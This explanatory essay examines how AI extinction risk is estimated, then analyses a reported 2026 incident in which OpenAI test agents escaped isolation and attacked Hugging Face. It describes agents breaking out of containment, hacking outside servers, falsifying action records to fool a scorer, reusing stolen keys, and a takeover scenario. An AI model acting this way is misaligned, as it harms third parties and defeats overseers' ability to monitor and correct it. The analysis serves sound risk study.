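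The same formula reduces confident high estimates. Suppose someone argues that advanced AI is 99% certain to cause human extinction. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would then be 5%, the overall risk is about 80%, and the chance of survival rises from 1% to about 20%. Ord and colleagues note this symmetry but concentrate on low estimates. A small chance of error hardly changes a middling estimate, but arguments about future AI are less reliable than published physics, so their chance of error is larger. If an argument for a 10% risk is as likely to be flawed as sound, and the risk would otherwise be 1%, the overall risk is 5.5%.

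One objection is that the formula could justify banning anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that if there is no plausible way for the pencil to cause a disaster, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world. It is harder to estimate the risk that remains if a safety argument is flawed. They concede that people have very little idea what value to give this risk for the collider, even though the answer depends almost entirely on it. For both colliders and AI, independent safety arguments help most, because all of them would have to fail together. For example, a developer may argue that a model is safe because it scored low on dangerous tasks, but that argument fails if the model underperformed on purpose. The developer would have a second argument if the model also lacked access to the tools it would need to cause harm.

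### Reactors and space shuttles

Nuclear engineers split a possible accident into component failures, such as a burst pipe or a pump that doesn't start, and estimate the probability of each from test and maintenance records. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study used this method to estimate about one core melt for every 20,000 years of reactor operation. A review for the nuclear regulator in 1978 supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The following March, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

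The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once every 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly that long, and five cores have melted in three accidents, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident every 6,700 reactor-years, or one melted core every 4,000, which is three to five times the study's rate. Chance could account for some of the gap, since three or more accidents would happen about 8% of the time if the study's rate were correct. The study also examined two American reactors, not a Soviet design like Chernobyl's. Its estimate was respectably close. At Fukushima, though, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators, and analysts who treat such failures as independent will miss accidents of that kind.

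NASA managers greatly underestimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could fly a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the end of the program, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

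Both fields also had near misses to learn from. A relief valve stuck open at an Ohio reactor 18 months before the same fault helped cause the accident at Three Mile Island. Hot gas had damaged the shuttle's seals on flights before the *Challenger* disaster.

AI developers have few of these advantages. A type of pump changes little in ten years, but a new version often replaces an AI model within months, and nobody has a list of the parts that would have to fail before AI caused a catastrophe. Unlike a pump, a criminal using AI looks for the weakest point in a system. Physics limits the energy a reactor can release, but no accepted theory gives an upper limit on what a future AI system could do. The nuclear estimates were off by a factor of three to five even with all these advantages, so an estimate for AI should have a much wider range.

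### Choosing what to compare AI with

A *reference class* is a set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new event. Car insurers, for example, use drivers of a similar age in the same city. People have proposed several reference classes for human extinction from AI, which give very different starting probabilities. The table uses the rule of succession for classes with no events, and its numbers of inventions and predictions are made up for illustration.

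| Reference class | Record | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| All important inventions | no extinctions in 1,000 cases | 0.1% |
| Technologies that transformed whole societies | no extinctions in 20 cases | 4.5% |
| Vertebrate species at the natural rate | 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century | 0.02% per century |
| Vertebrate species from 1900 to 2050 | 117 times the natural rate | 2.3% per century |
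| Predictions that humanity would soon end | none correct in 50 cases | 1.9% |

The species figures come from *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, which calculates the higher rate by assuming that species now close to extinction will be gone by 2050. Both rates describe the same kind of animal, but the higher one seems more relevant to someone who thinks of advanced AI as a more capable competitor, because humans have caused most of the recent extinctions. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool that people own will see no reason to use species figures at all.

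Nobody would have survived to count a correct prediction of extinction, so the record of past predictions can contain only false alarms, even though they seem like the most direct comparison. It is also easy to change which predictions are counted. They could include religious prophecies, or only scientists' warnings about a technology they were building, of which there have been very few. If all warnings of disaster are counted, some were right.

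More data would make each row more accurate but wouldn't show which row to use. That choice depends on which features of AI matter for the outcome, and the two sides disagree about that. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that none of the proposed classes is close enough to be useful. It quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who argues that even an event as unusual as Greece leaving the euro belongs to broader classes, such as failed negotiations. The paper replies that extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past.

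That is a good reason to distrust any single row. Using several rows still shows how much an estimate depends on the choice of comparison, which here changes it by a factor of more than 200. It can also expose selective arguments, such as when someone cites every failed prophecy but no extinct species.

### Decisions without a number

A government that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide whether to act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials, but someone still had to decide whether to launch. In the example from the first section, a $1 billion precaution would prevent a $100 billion harm. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of that harm is above 1%, so officials who reject it because nobody can calculate the risk are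 acting as if the chance were lower.

This reply shows that some probability is always assumed, but it doesn't make any particular figure reliable. The critical essay mainly objects to governments using such forecasts to justify restrictions, not to companies or academics using them. It argues that a government that restricts what people may do must give them reasons they can examine rather than a guess.

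Its own advice also relies on guesses. It recommends that governments reject restrictions on AI development, partly because of a prediction that restrictions would increase the risk, and it favors policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Such policies might be enough if the risk were one in a million, but relying on them might be reckless if it were one in ten.

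## Expert probabilities of catastrophe and extinction

Many people who warn about AI put the chance of disaster near 10%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest, though Hubinger stayed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists similar estimates. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction, and Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

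These similar numbers describe different events. Hubinger's has a deadline, and Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes far short of extinction. Others avoid numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

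People who speak out in public are not a random sample of experts. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are unrepresentative.

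### Surveys and a tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting things such as the outcomes of elections and wars, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. In the results, published in 2023, a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

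AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys a much larger group. It collected answers for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

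| Respondents | Answered in | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2024 | the same | 10% | 18.3% |

The researchers disagree widely. In 2024 a quarter of them said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

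*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the AI Impacts question, and their average answer was 10.2%. The models' training data probably included many articles about such surveys, so this result adds little independent evidence.

### How wording changes the answer

Some of the gap between the tournament and the surveys exists because their questions cover different outcomes. AI Impacts counts scenarios in which humans permanently lose control of their future without dying out, while the tournament's extinction question does not. Tournament participants also estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The median was about 12% among the AI experts and 2% among the superforecasters, several times their figures for extinction.

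Experts give higher probabilities when the threshold for catastrophe is even lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused losses of more than $100 billion. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, AI would add $100 billion in losses within five years by raising that cost by 4%.

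Survey answers can also be inconsistent when the wording of a question changes. Grace (2022) reported a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, but 10% for the same outcome from humans' inability to control AI. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the difference, but people also tend to find a specific story more plausible than a general category.

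The effect is even larger for questions about dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

Even careful readers can lose track of what experts were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average expert expected 23% to say so. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected this after criticism.

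### Who answers, and how they round

AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. Their average answer was 18.3%. Nobody knows what the others would have said, but if their average had been 2%, the average for everyone invited would be a little under 4%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If others refused for the same reason, the results are too high. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

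The audience at a public event on AI risk is an extreme case of self-selection. Before one such event at Harvard, audience members gave an average answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference from the AI Impacts result.

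Rounding can make a small change in opinion look large. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so the median tends to jump between popular values such as 5% and 10%. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10%, perhaps 5% again. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which is a better guide to how much opinion changed than the doubling of the median.

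The mean and the median also measure different things. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The median gives a typical respondent's answer. Someone who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right should use the mean, but must accept that one person's answer accounts for most of it.

### Forecasters' record on AI

People who forecast AI progress have often underestimated it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in 2024. If researchers had fully accounted for the trend in 2022, there would have been no reason to expect the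 2024 estimate to move closer rather than further away.

Newer forecasts may have the same problem. In April 2026, the best AI system could do software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on the standing panel expected this task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Both forecasts imply that the length doubles about every seven months. If it doubled every 4.2 months, as AISI estimated from METR's data, it would reach about six hours by the end of the year.

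In the institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the annual chance that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to about 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain safeguards. Most of the experts expected no model to reach that level before 2030, but tests suggested that one already had.

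This shows that the experts underestimated the models, but it doesn't confirm the 1.5% estimate. Their forecast about the test could be checked within months, whereas an annual risk of 1.5% would most likely produce no epidemic for decades. The 2025 laboratory trial also showed that good answers to written questions don't necessarily let novices do the physical work.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction. The superforecasters' 0.38% might be too low because they expected AI to improve slowly. But the estimate also depends on whether a very capable system would try to harm people and whether people could stop it, and questions about test scores can't be used to check those judgements. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the tournament's settled questions and how worried about extinction they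 were in their long-range forecasts.

### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, but they think none resembles extinction from AI closely enough. The second is to calculate it from a tested theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroids, but there is no such theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is the forecaster's own judgement, which they think amounts to a guess unless it draws on one of the other two.

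Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores can't reveal which forecasters overestimate rare events, so a good track record doesn't make a forecaster's guess about such events worth trusting. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be confident of detecting that the other is better.

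That number depends on their setup, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and very few of the events are rare. If both answered the same questions, and all the events had true chances below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A simpler check works with 500 unrelated events. If a forecaster gives each a 1% chance, about five should happen, so if none does, the estimates are probably too high. But nobody has 500 events that resemble extinction from AI, and a forecaster who is well calibrated on bank failures or volcanic eruptions may not be calibrated on AI.

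Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why estimates might be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to join forecasting communities. They leave out reasons for underestimation because they think people who want restrictions have the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it can't establish whether the estimates are too high or too low.

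Defenders of forecasting reply that people who reject numerical forecasts still make predictions, but in vaguer words. Forecasts can also be useful for unusual events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. The invasion began 13 days later. Defenders add that a change in someone's estimate after new evidence can be informative even if the estimate itself is not.

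The Ukraine example shows that forecasting isn't hopeless without close precedents. But countries had invaded their neighbors before, Russian troops were visibly gathering, and forecasters learned within weeks whether they were right. None of this is true of extinction from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest here. A government that restricted AI because a survey's median was 10% could not explain where the 10% came from. The defenders have a stronger argument when they point out that Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice depends on a forecast about what restrictions would do.

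Both sides support forecasting AI's performance and economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor support these forecasts because people can check them, and the defenders want to use them to find out whose picture of AI is most accurate.

### Splitting extinction into stages

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the path to AI catastrophe by 2070 into six stages, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied the estimates to get about 5%. He later raised this to about 10%.

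In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, written for an essay contest in 2022, the health economist Bates adapted the stages and asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each. Bates assumed that someone builds the AI and added a stage to exclude cases where people deliberately use it to cause a catastrophe.

| Stage, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Average in Bates's survey |
|---|---|---|
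| Developers are able to build advanced AI by 2070 | 65% | assumed |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 97.2% |
| AI with safe goals is much harder to build than AI that only looks safe | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic | – | 62.5% |
| It gets the chance to do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 57.0% |
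| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| **All stages** | **5%** | **18.7%** |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%, but Bates's headline figure is 1.6%. To get it, he had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each stage, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. One very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give a product of about 1.3%.

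Most of the results were low, with about half below 3%, but about one in 20 was above 50%. Their simple average was around 15%. The 1.6% is the *geometric mean*, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. It gives a better idea of a typical result when the results differ by orders of magnitude. For example, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 10% is 1%, while their simple average is 5.05%.

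### Why 1.6% is not the probability

If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the chance of catastrophe is the average of the two, 5.05%. The geometric mean doesn't give this chance, so a reader who accepts the rest of Bates's method should put the risk at about 15%. Bates concedes that it is debatable whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and he would prefer that readers look at the whole distribution.

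He took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have found no alien civilizations. If a coin toss decides whether the galaxy contains ten billion civilizations or none, the average is five billion, yet there is a 50% chance that humans are alone. The average is misleading in this example because the question is whether there are any civilizations, not how many. But each of Bates's results is the probability of a single event. If a coin toss decides whether that probability is 20% or zero, the chance of the event is 10%.

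Picking each stage's answer separately from different people's responses also makes the average result too low if the people who give high answers at one stage give high answers at the others. The same problem arises when analysts multiply average success rates for attackers of differing skill. Bates acknowledges that his method works badly when answers at different stages are related. When he asked the same 42 people directly for the overall risk, their average answer was 23.2%.

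He also notes that the model considers only one advanced AI. If people contained the first but later ones could still escape, the risk would be higher than the model's estimate. The risk could also be lower, because the respondents were volunteers from a community that already worried about AI.

Part of his argument still holds despite these objections. If the risk is probably below 3% but might be above 50%, research that shows which is true would be worth much more than a more precise average. Bates finds that answers about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI would help most in distinguishing the two cases.

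### Could AI kill everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from what extinction would physically require instead of asking experts for probabilities. RAND's researchers examined whether an AI system could cause extinction through nuclear war, an engineered disease or deliberate heating of the climate, and looked for reasons why it couldn't.

The researchers considered extinction from nuclear war unlikely, because even the use of all existing warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease would have to reach nearly everyone, including isolated groups. If it killed 99.99% of people, more than 800,000 would still be alive, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. They could not rule out extinction from disease, or from large releases of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. But they thought each route would be extremely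 difficult and slow, which would give people time to notice and respond.

They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain its machines had died. This list gives people specific things to watch for, which a survey answer does not. An AI that still needed human technicians would destroy itself by killing them, though that might not deter it.

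The physical obstacles may be larger than some warnings suggest. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor trained in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that a design for a virus is far from a working virus, since a mistake in the order or conditions of assembly can ruin it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that a smarter system could trick people into doing such work for it. Larsen describes a possibility without showing that it is likely, though Xing's example also depends on people doing the laboratory work.

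RAND's approach can't account for a method that nobody has thought of, and a system much more capable than its designers might find one. The study also gives no probability, and it leaves out permanent disempowerment, which requires far less than killing everyone. So it is a good check on claims that AI will kill every human within ten years, but it provides little evidence about the broader event in the AI Impacts survey.

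### What a stated 10% conveys

People who give a figure of 10% often mean that they take the danger seriously but think it will probably not happen. Axios suggests that people inside AI companies may use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and points out that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug. People also disagree about how low an estimate must be to count as optimistic. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

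A reader can ask what event the 10% covers, by what date, and what the speaker assumes governments will do. One of Hanania's readers suggests that some estimates may be low because the forecaster expects strict regulation. If so, those estimates are not a reason to avoid regulation, because they would be higher without it.

It also helps to ask how people arrived at their estimates, because two people can give the same number for different reasons. One person may say 10% because every scenario they consider has about that risk. Another may reach 10% by assuming a one in five chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, in which case they would put the risk at 50%, and almost no danger otherwise. Evidence about how hard AI is to control would change the second person's estimate much more.

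If Hubinger's 10% is right, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the decade, so survival would be only weak evidence against his estimate. To test his view sooner, people would need to know what he expects to see before then, such as AI systems that deceive their developers or resist being shut down, and what he would expect if he were wrong.

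## Evidence for claims that AI could escape human control

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe often predict that warning signs will come first, such as AI systems that deceive their developers. Some of those signs appeared in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Some commentators saw the break-in as an early stage of catastrophe, others saw it as an ordinary security failure, and a few suspected a marketing stunt.

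### The parts of the claim

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. A claim that this will cause mass harm has four parts, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Part of the claim | Evidence so far | What still rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can act for long periods without help | tests on long tasks; agents that ran for days in July 2026 | whether they could continue without a company's computers |
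| They pursue aims against instructions | documented in tests and, since 2026, in attacks on real companies | whether they would pursue lasting aims of their own, not just a better test score |
| They can avoid correction | falsified records; an attack that OpenAI missed for days | whether they could prevent people from stopping them after discovery |
| They can cause harm on the claimed scale | break-ins with limited damage | whether they could kill many people or seize power |

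All four have to be true of the same systems at the same time. But greater capability would probably make several of them more likely, so multiplying four separately estimated probabilities could understate the risk.

### Long tasks and self-replication

METR's time horizon is a common measure of autonomy, but it doesn't show how long a model can keep running. METR also couldn't measure it reliably for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, because of cheating. The attack is more informative. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many agents ran for several days. One gave its notes to another agent with a larger computing budget, so a project could outlast the agent that started it.

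Self-replication would make an AI system harder to stop, because people would have to find every copy. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests the skills this requires: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. By December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two newer models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, though AISI thought a real attempt would probably fail.

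These tests measured separate skills in artificial settings, and the models are now old, so the failures are weak evidence about current systems. According to OpenAI's account of the July attack, agents took passwords, code and data, but the account includes no case of an agent copying its own weights to an outside computer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 7 OpenAI restarted a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and using login details that people had left exposed online. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an internal server in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined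 the attack on Hugging Face.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that between July 11 and 13 the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, though SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* notes that this finding rested on the company's own investigation.

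The known harm from the attack is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk in New York's RAISE Act. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that the harm might have been far greater if the agents had chosen a more critical target with weaker security. That is plausible, but Hugging Face was unusually exposed. Willison (2026) quotes a commentator who notes that it has to run models and code from untrusted sources. The attack is therefore better evidence of the risk to poorly defended targets, such as a hospital with weak security, than to well-defended ones, such as a bank with strong security.

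The timing makes it hard to believe that the attack was a marketing stunt. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own test until July 20, but it stopped the test that day and had shut down nearly all work with the main model's family by July 23. People regained control within days once they knew what was happening, but they took much longer to notice it.

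### What the agents wanted

Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the hidden text for any ExploitGym task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI describes the attack more simply, as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

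METR's account is more specific and draws on the written reasoning of about 1,300 agents. But the three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to these terms and proposed legally requiring companies to submit to investigations after serious incidents.

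The instructions limited agents to the flaw they had been given. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, and that they joined partly to help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. At least one refused and called the attack malicious. But most agents never used the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, so a reporter could accurately cite either percentage, depending on which agents they counted.

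METR found that at least 96 agents, about 7% of those it examined, falsified records of what they had done. All the cases it found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But people would use the same records to check what an agent had done, so the ability to falsify them could help an AI system avoid correction, whatever its motive.

Two other events show that habits and access can outlast the agents that first had them. On July 6 OpenAI replaced a server that agents had taken over, which also erased a message board, but by July 8 agents had built new ones. OpenAI had trained the main model while agents were using such boards. Then, on July 19, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. Neither event shows agents defeating a deliberate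 correction, because in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents at OpenAI didn't know about the message board, and the company discovered the theft of the keys only after July 19.

### The part played by misconfiguration

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had also set impossible tasks by mistake. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

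OpenAI had also had warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on June 27 led investigators to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 OpenAI found that someone had taken over a server with administrator rights. It fixed the known flaws and resumed its cyber tests two days later.

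The models had also learned to behave this way, so misconfiguration is only part of the explanation. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the main model and found that cheating and unauthorized probing of computer systems had increased over time. Some of these attempts had succeeded and earned the model a reward, which made it more likely to try again.

In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the model's tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when it had the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI sells the product and benefits from this result, so other researchers should repeat the tests. Even if the result is right, a few agents could still matter, since a hundredth of 1,200 agents is 12 and a single agent started the main message board.

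Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have said that their models hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes misconfigured tests going back to April. In one case, malicious software from an Anthropic model ran on 15 systems. METR says that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. The behavior therefore occurs in more than one company's models, though the companies may share the same careless approach to testing.

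### From a break-in to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks a takeover could be close. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in a personal capacity, she compares the attack with the simpler cheating known six months earlier and says it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." In her scenario, agents secretly establish a lasting presence on an AI company's own computers, which she expects them to be capable of by about the end of February 2027. They then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the hidden group gains control of it, and by then governments and armies may depend on its systems.

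Her "50%" is an impression rather than a measurement, and it depends on the scale. If a takeover needed a million cooperating agents, going from one agent to a thousand would be 50% of the way if each tenfold increase counted equally, but only 0.1% if each additional agent counted equally.

The keys that agents reused on July 19 are some evidence for the start of this scenario, because they show how one group's access can help a later one. But the agents in the attack still depended on computers they didn't control, which is evidence against it. Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 of the attack's main coordinators, and the attack then faded. METR thinks an outside process probably killed the agents. Cotra concedes that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they could have been if they had wanted to fool people. METR's investigation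 didn't cover whether they would have done anything worse. The later steps of the scenario, from a hidden presence to control of a company and then of armies, are supported only by argument.

Many security professionals read the attack as a failure of containment. One quoted in Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." Klonick argues that OpenAI described its own mistake in a way that advertised its models, and that the evidence shows ordinary companies cutting corners.

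Klonick wrote in July, before the detailed reports. Those reports strengthened her case by revealing how many warnings OpenAI had missed, but they also revealed facts that her account doesn't explain, such as hundreds of agents knowingly joining an attack. Poor security can explain how an attack was possible, but not why the agents joined it. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* noted that the claim about the models' ability depended on whether they had discovered a new flaw or found a known one. OpenAI has since reported that the models discovered several new flaws.

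Both readings can be partly right, but the balance between them affects how much the incident should change anyone's estimate of the risk. The person in the previous section reached a 10% estimate of extinction by assuming a one in five chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, and a 50% risk of extinction if it is. Suppose an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening if AI is hard to control. If careless testing gave it a 60% chance even when AI is easy to control, the person's estimate should rise from 10% to about 14%. If careless testing gave it only a 10% chance, the estimate should rise to about 35%.

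Future incidents could help settle which reading is right. If companies fix their test environments and the break-ins stop while models keep improving, that would support Klonick's reading. If agents escape from well-built environments, or hide their actions from people and not just from a scorer, that would support Cotra's.

### Threat models that start with "if"

Cotra's scenario depends on agents first becoming able to maintain a secret presence. Bales calls a threat model *conditional* when it assesses the risk of catastrophe assuming that certain claims about the future are true. Such models let researchers study a danger before it exists, but readers can easily forget that the conclusions depend on those assumptions.

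A checker can separately estimate how likely agents are to gain an ability and how likely that ability is to lead to a takeover. Suppose there is a 30% chance that within a year agents will be able to maintain a secret presence, and a 5% chance that this leads to a takeover if they can. This route then adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk. If agents turn out to have the ability, the risk from this route rises to 5%, but the 5% estimate still has to be justified separately.

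To check the "if" part of a claim that AI could escape human control, someone has to turn it into a test with a set date. For example, a company could build a copy of its network, ask AI agents to hide in it, and measure how long its security staff take to find them. If the agents stayed hidden, that would show they have the ability to hide, but not that they would do so without being asked. The "if" part also has to assume less than the conclusion. Starting an argument with "if an AI system can overpower all of humanity" assumes most of what the argument needs to show.

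Events can also undermine an assumption that seemed safe. In his own model of how separate harms make one another worse, Bales assumes that AI agents won't have unlimited aims or use "radically unexpected strategies in pursuit of seemingly innocuous goals." The agents that attacked another company to pass a test came close to using such a strategy. Their aim was limited, so the rest of his assumption may still hold, but it now needs a defense.

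### A sceptical paper and later events

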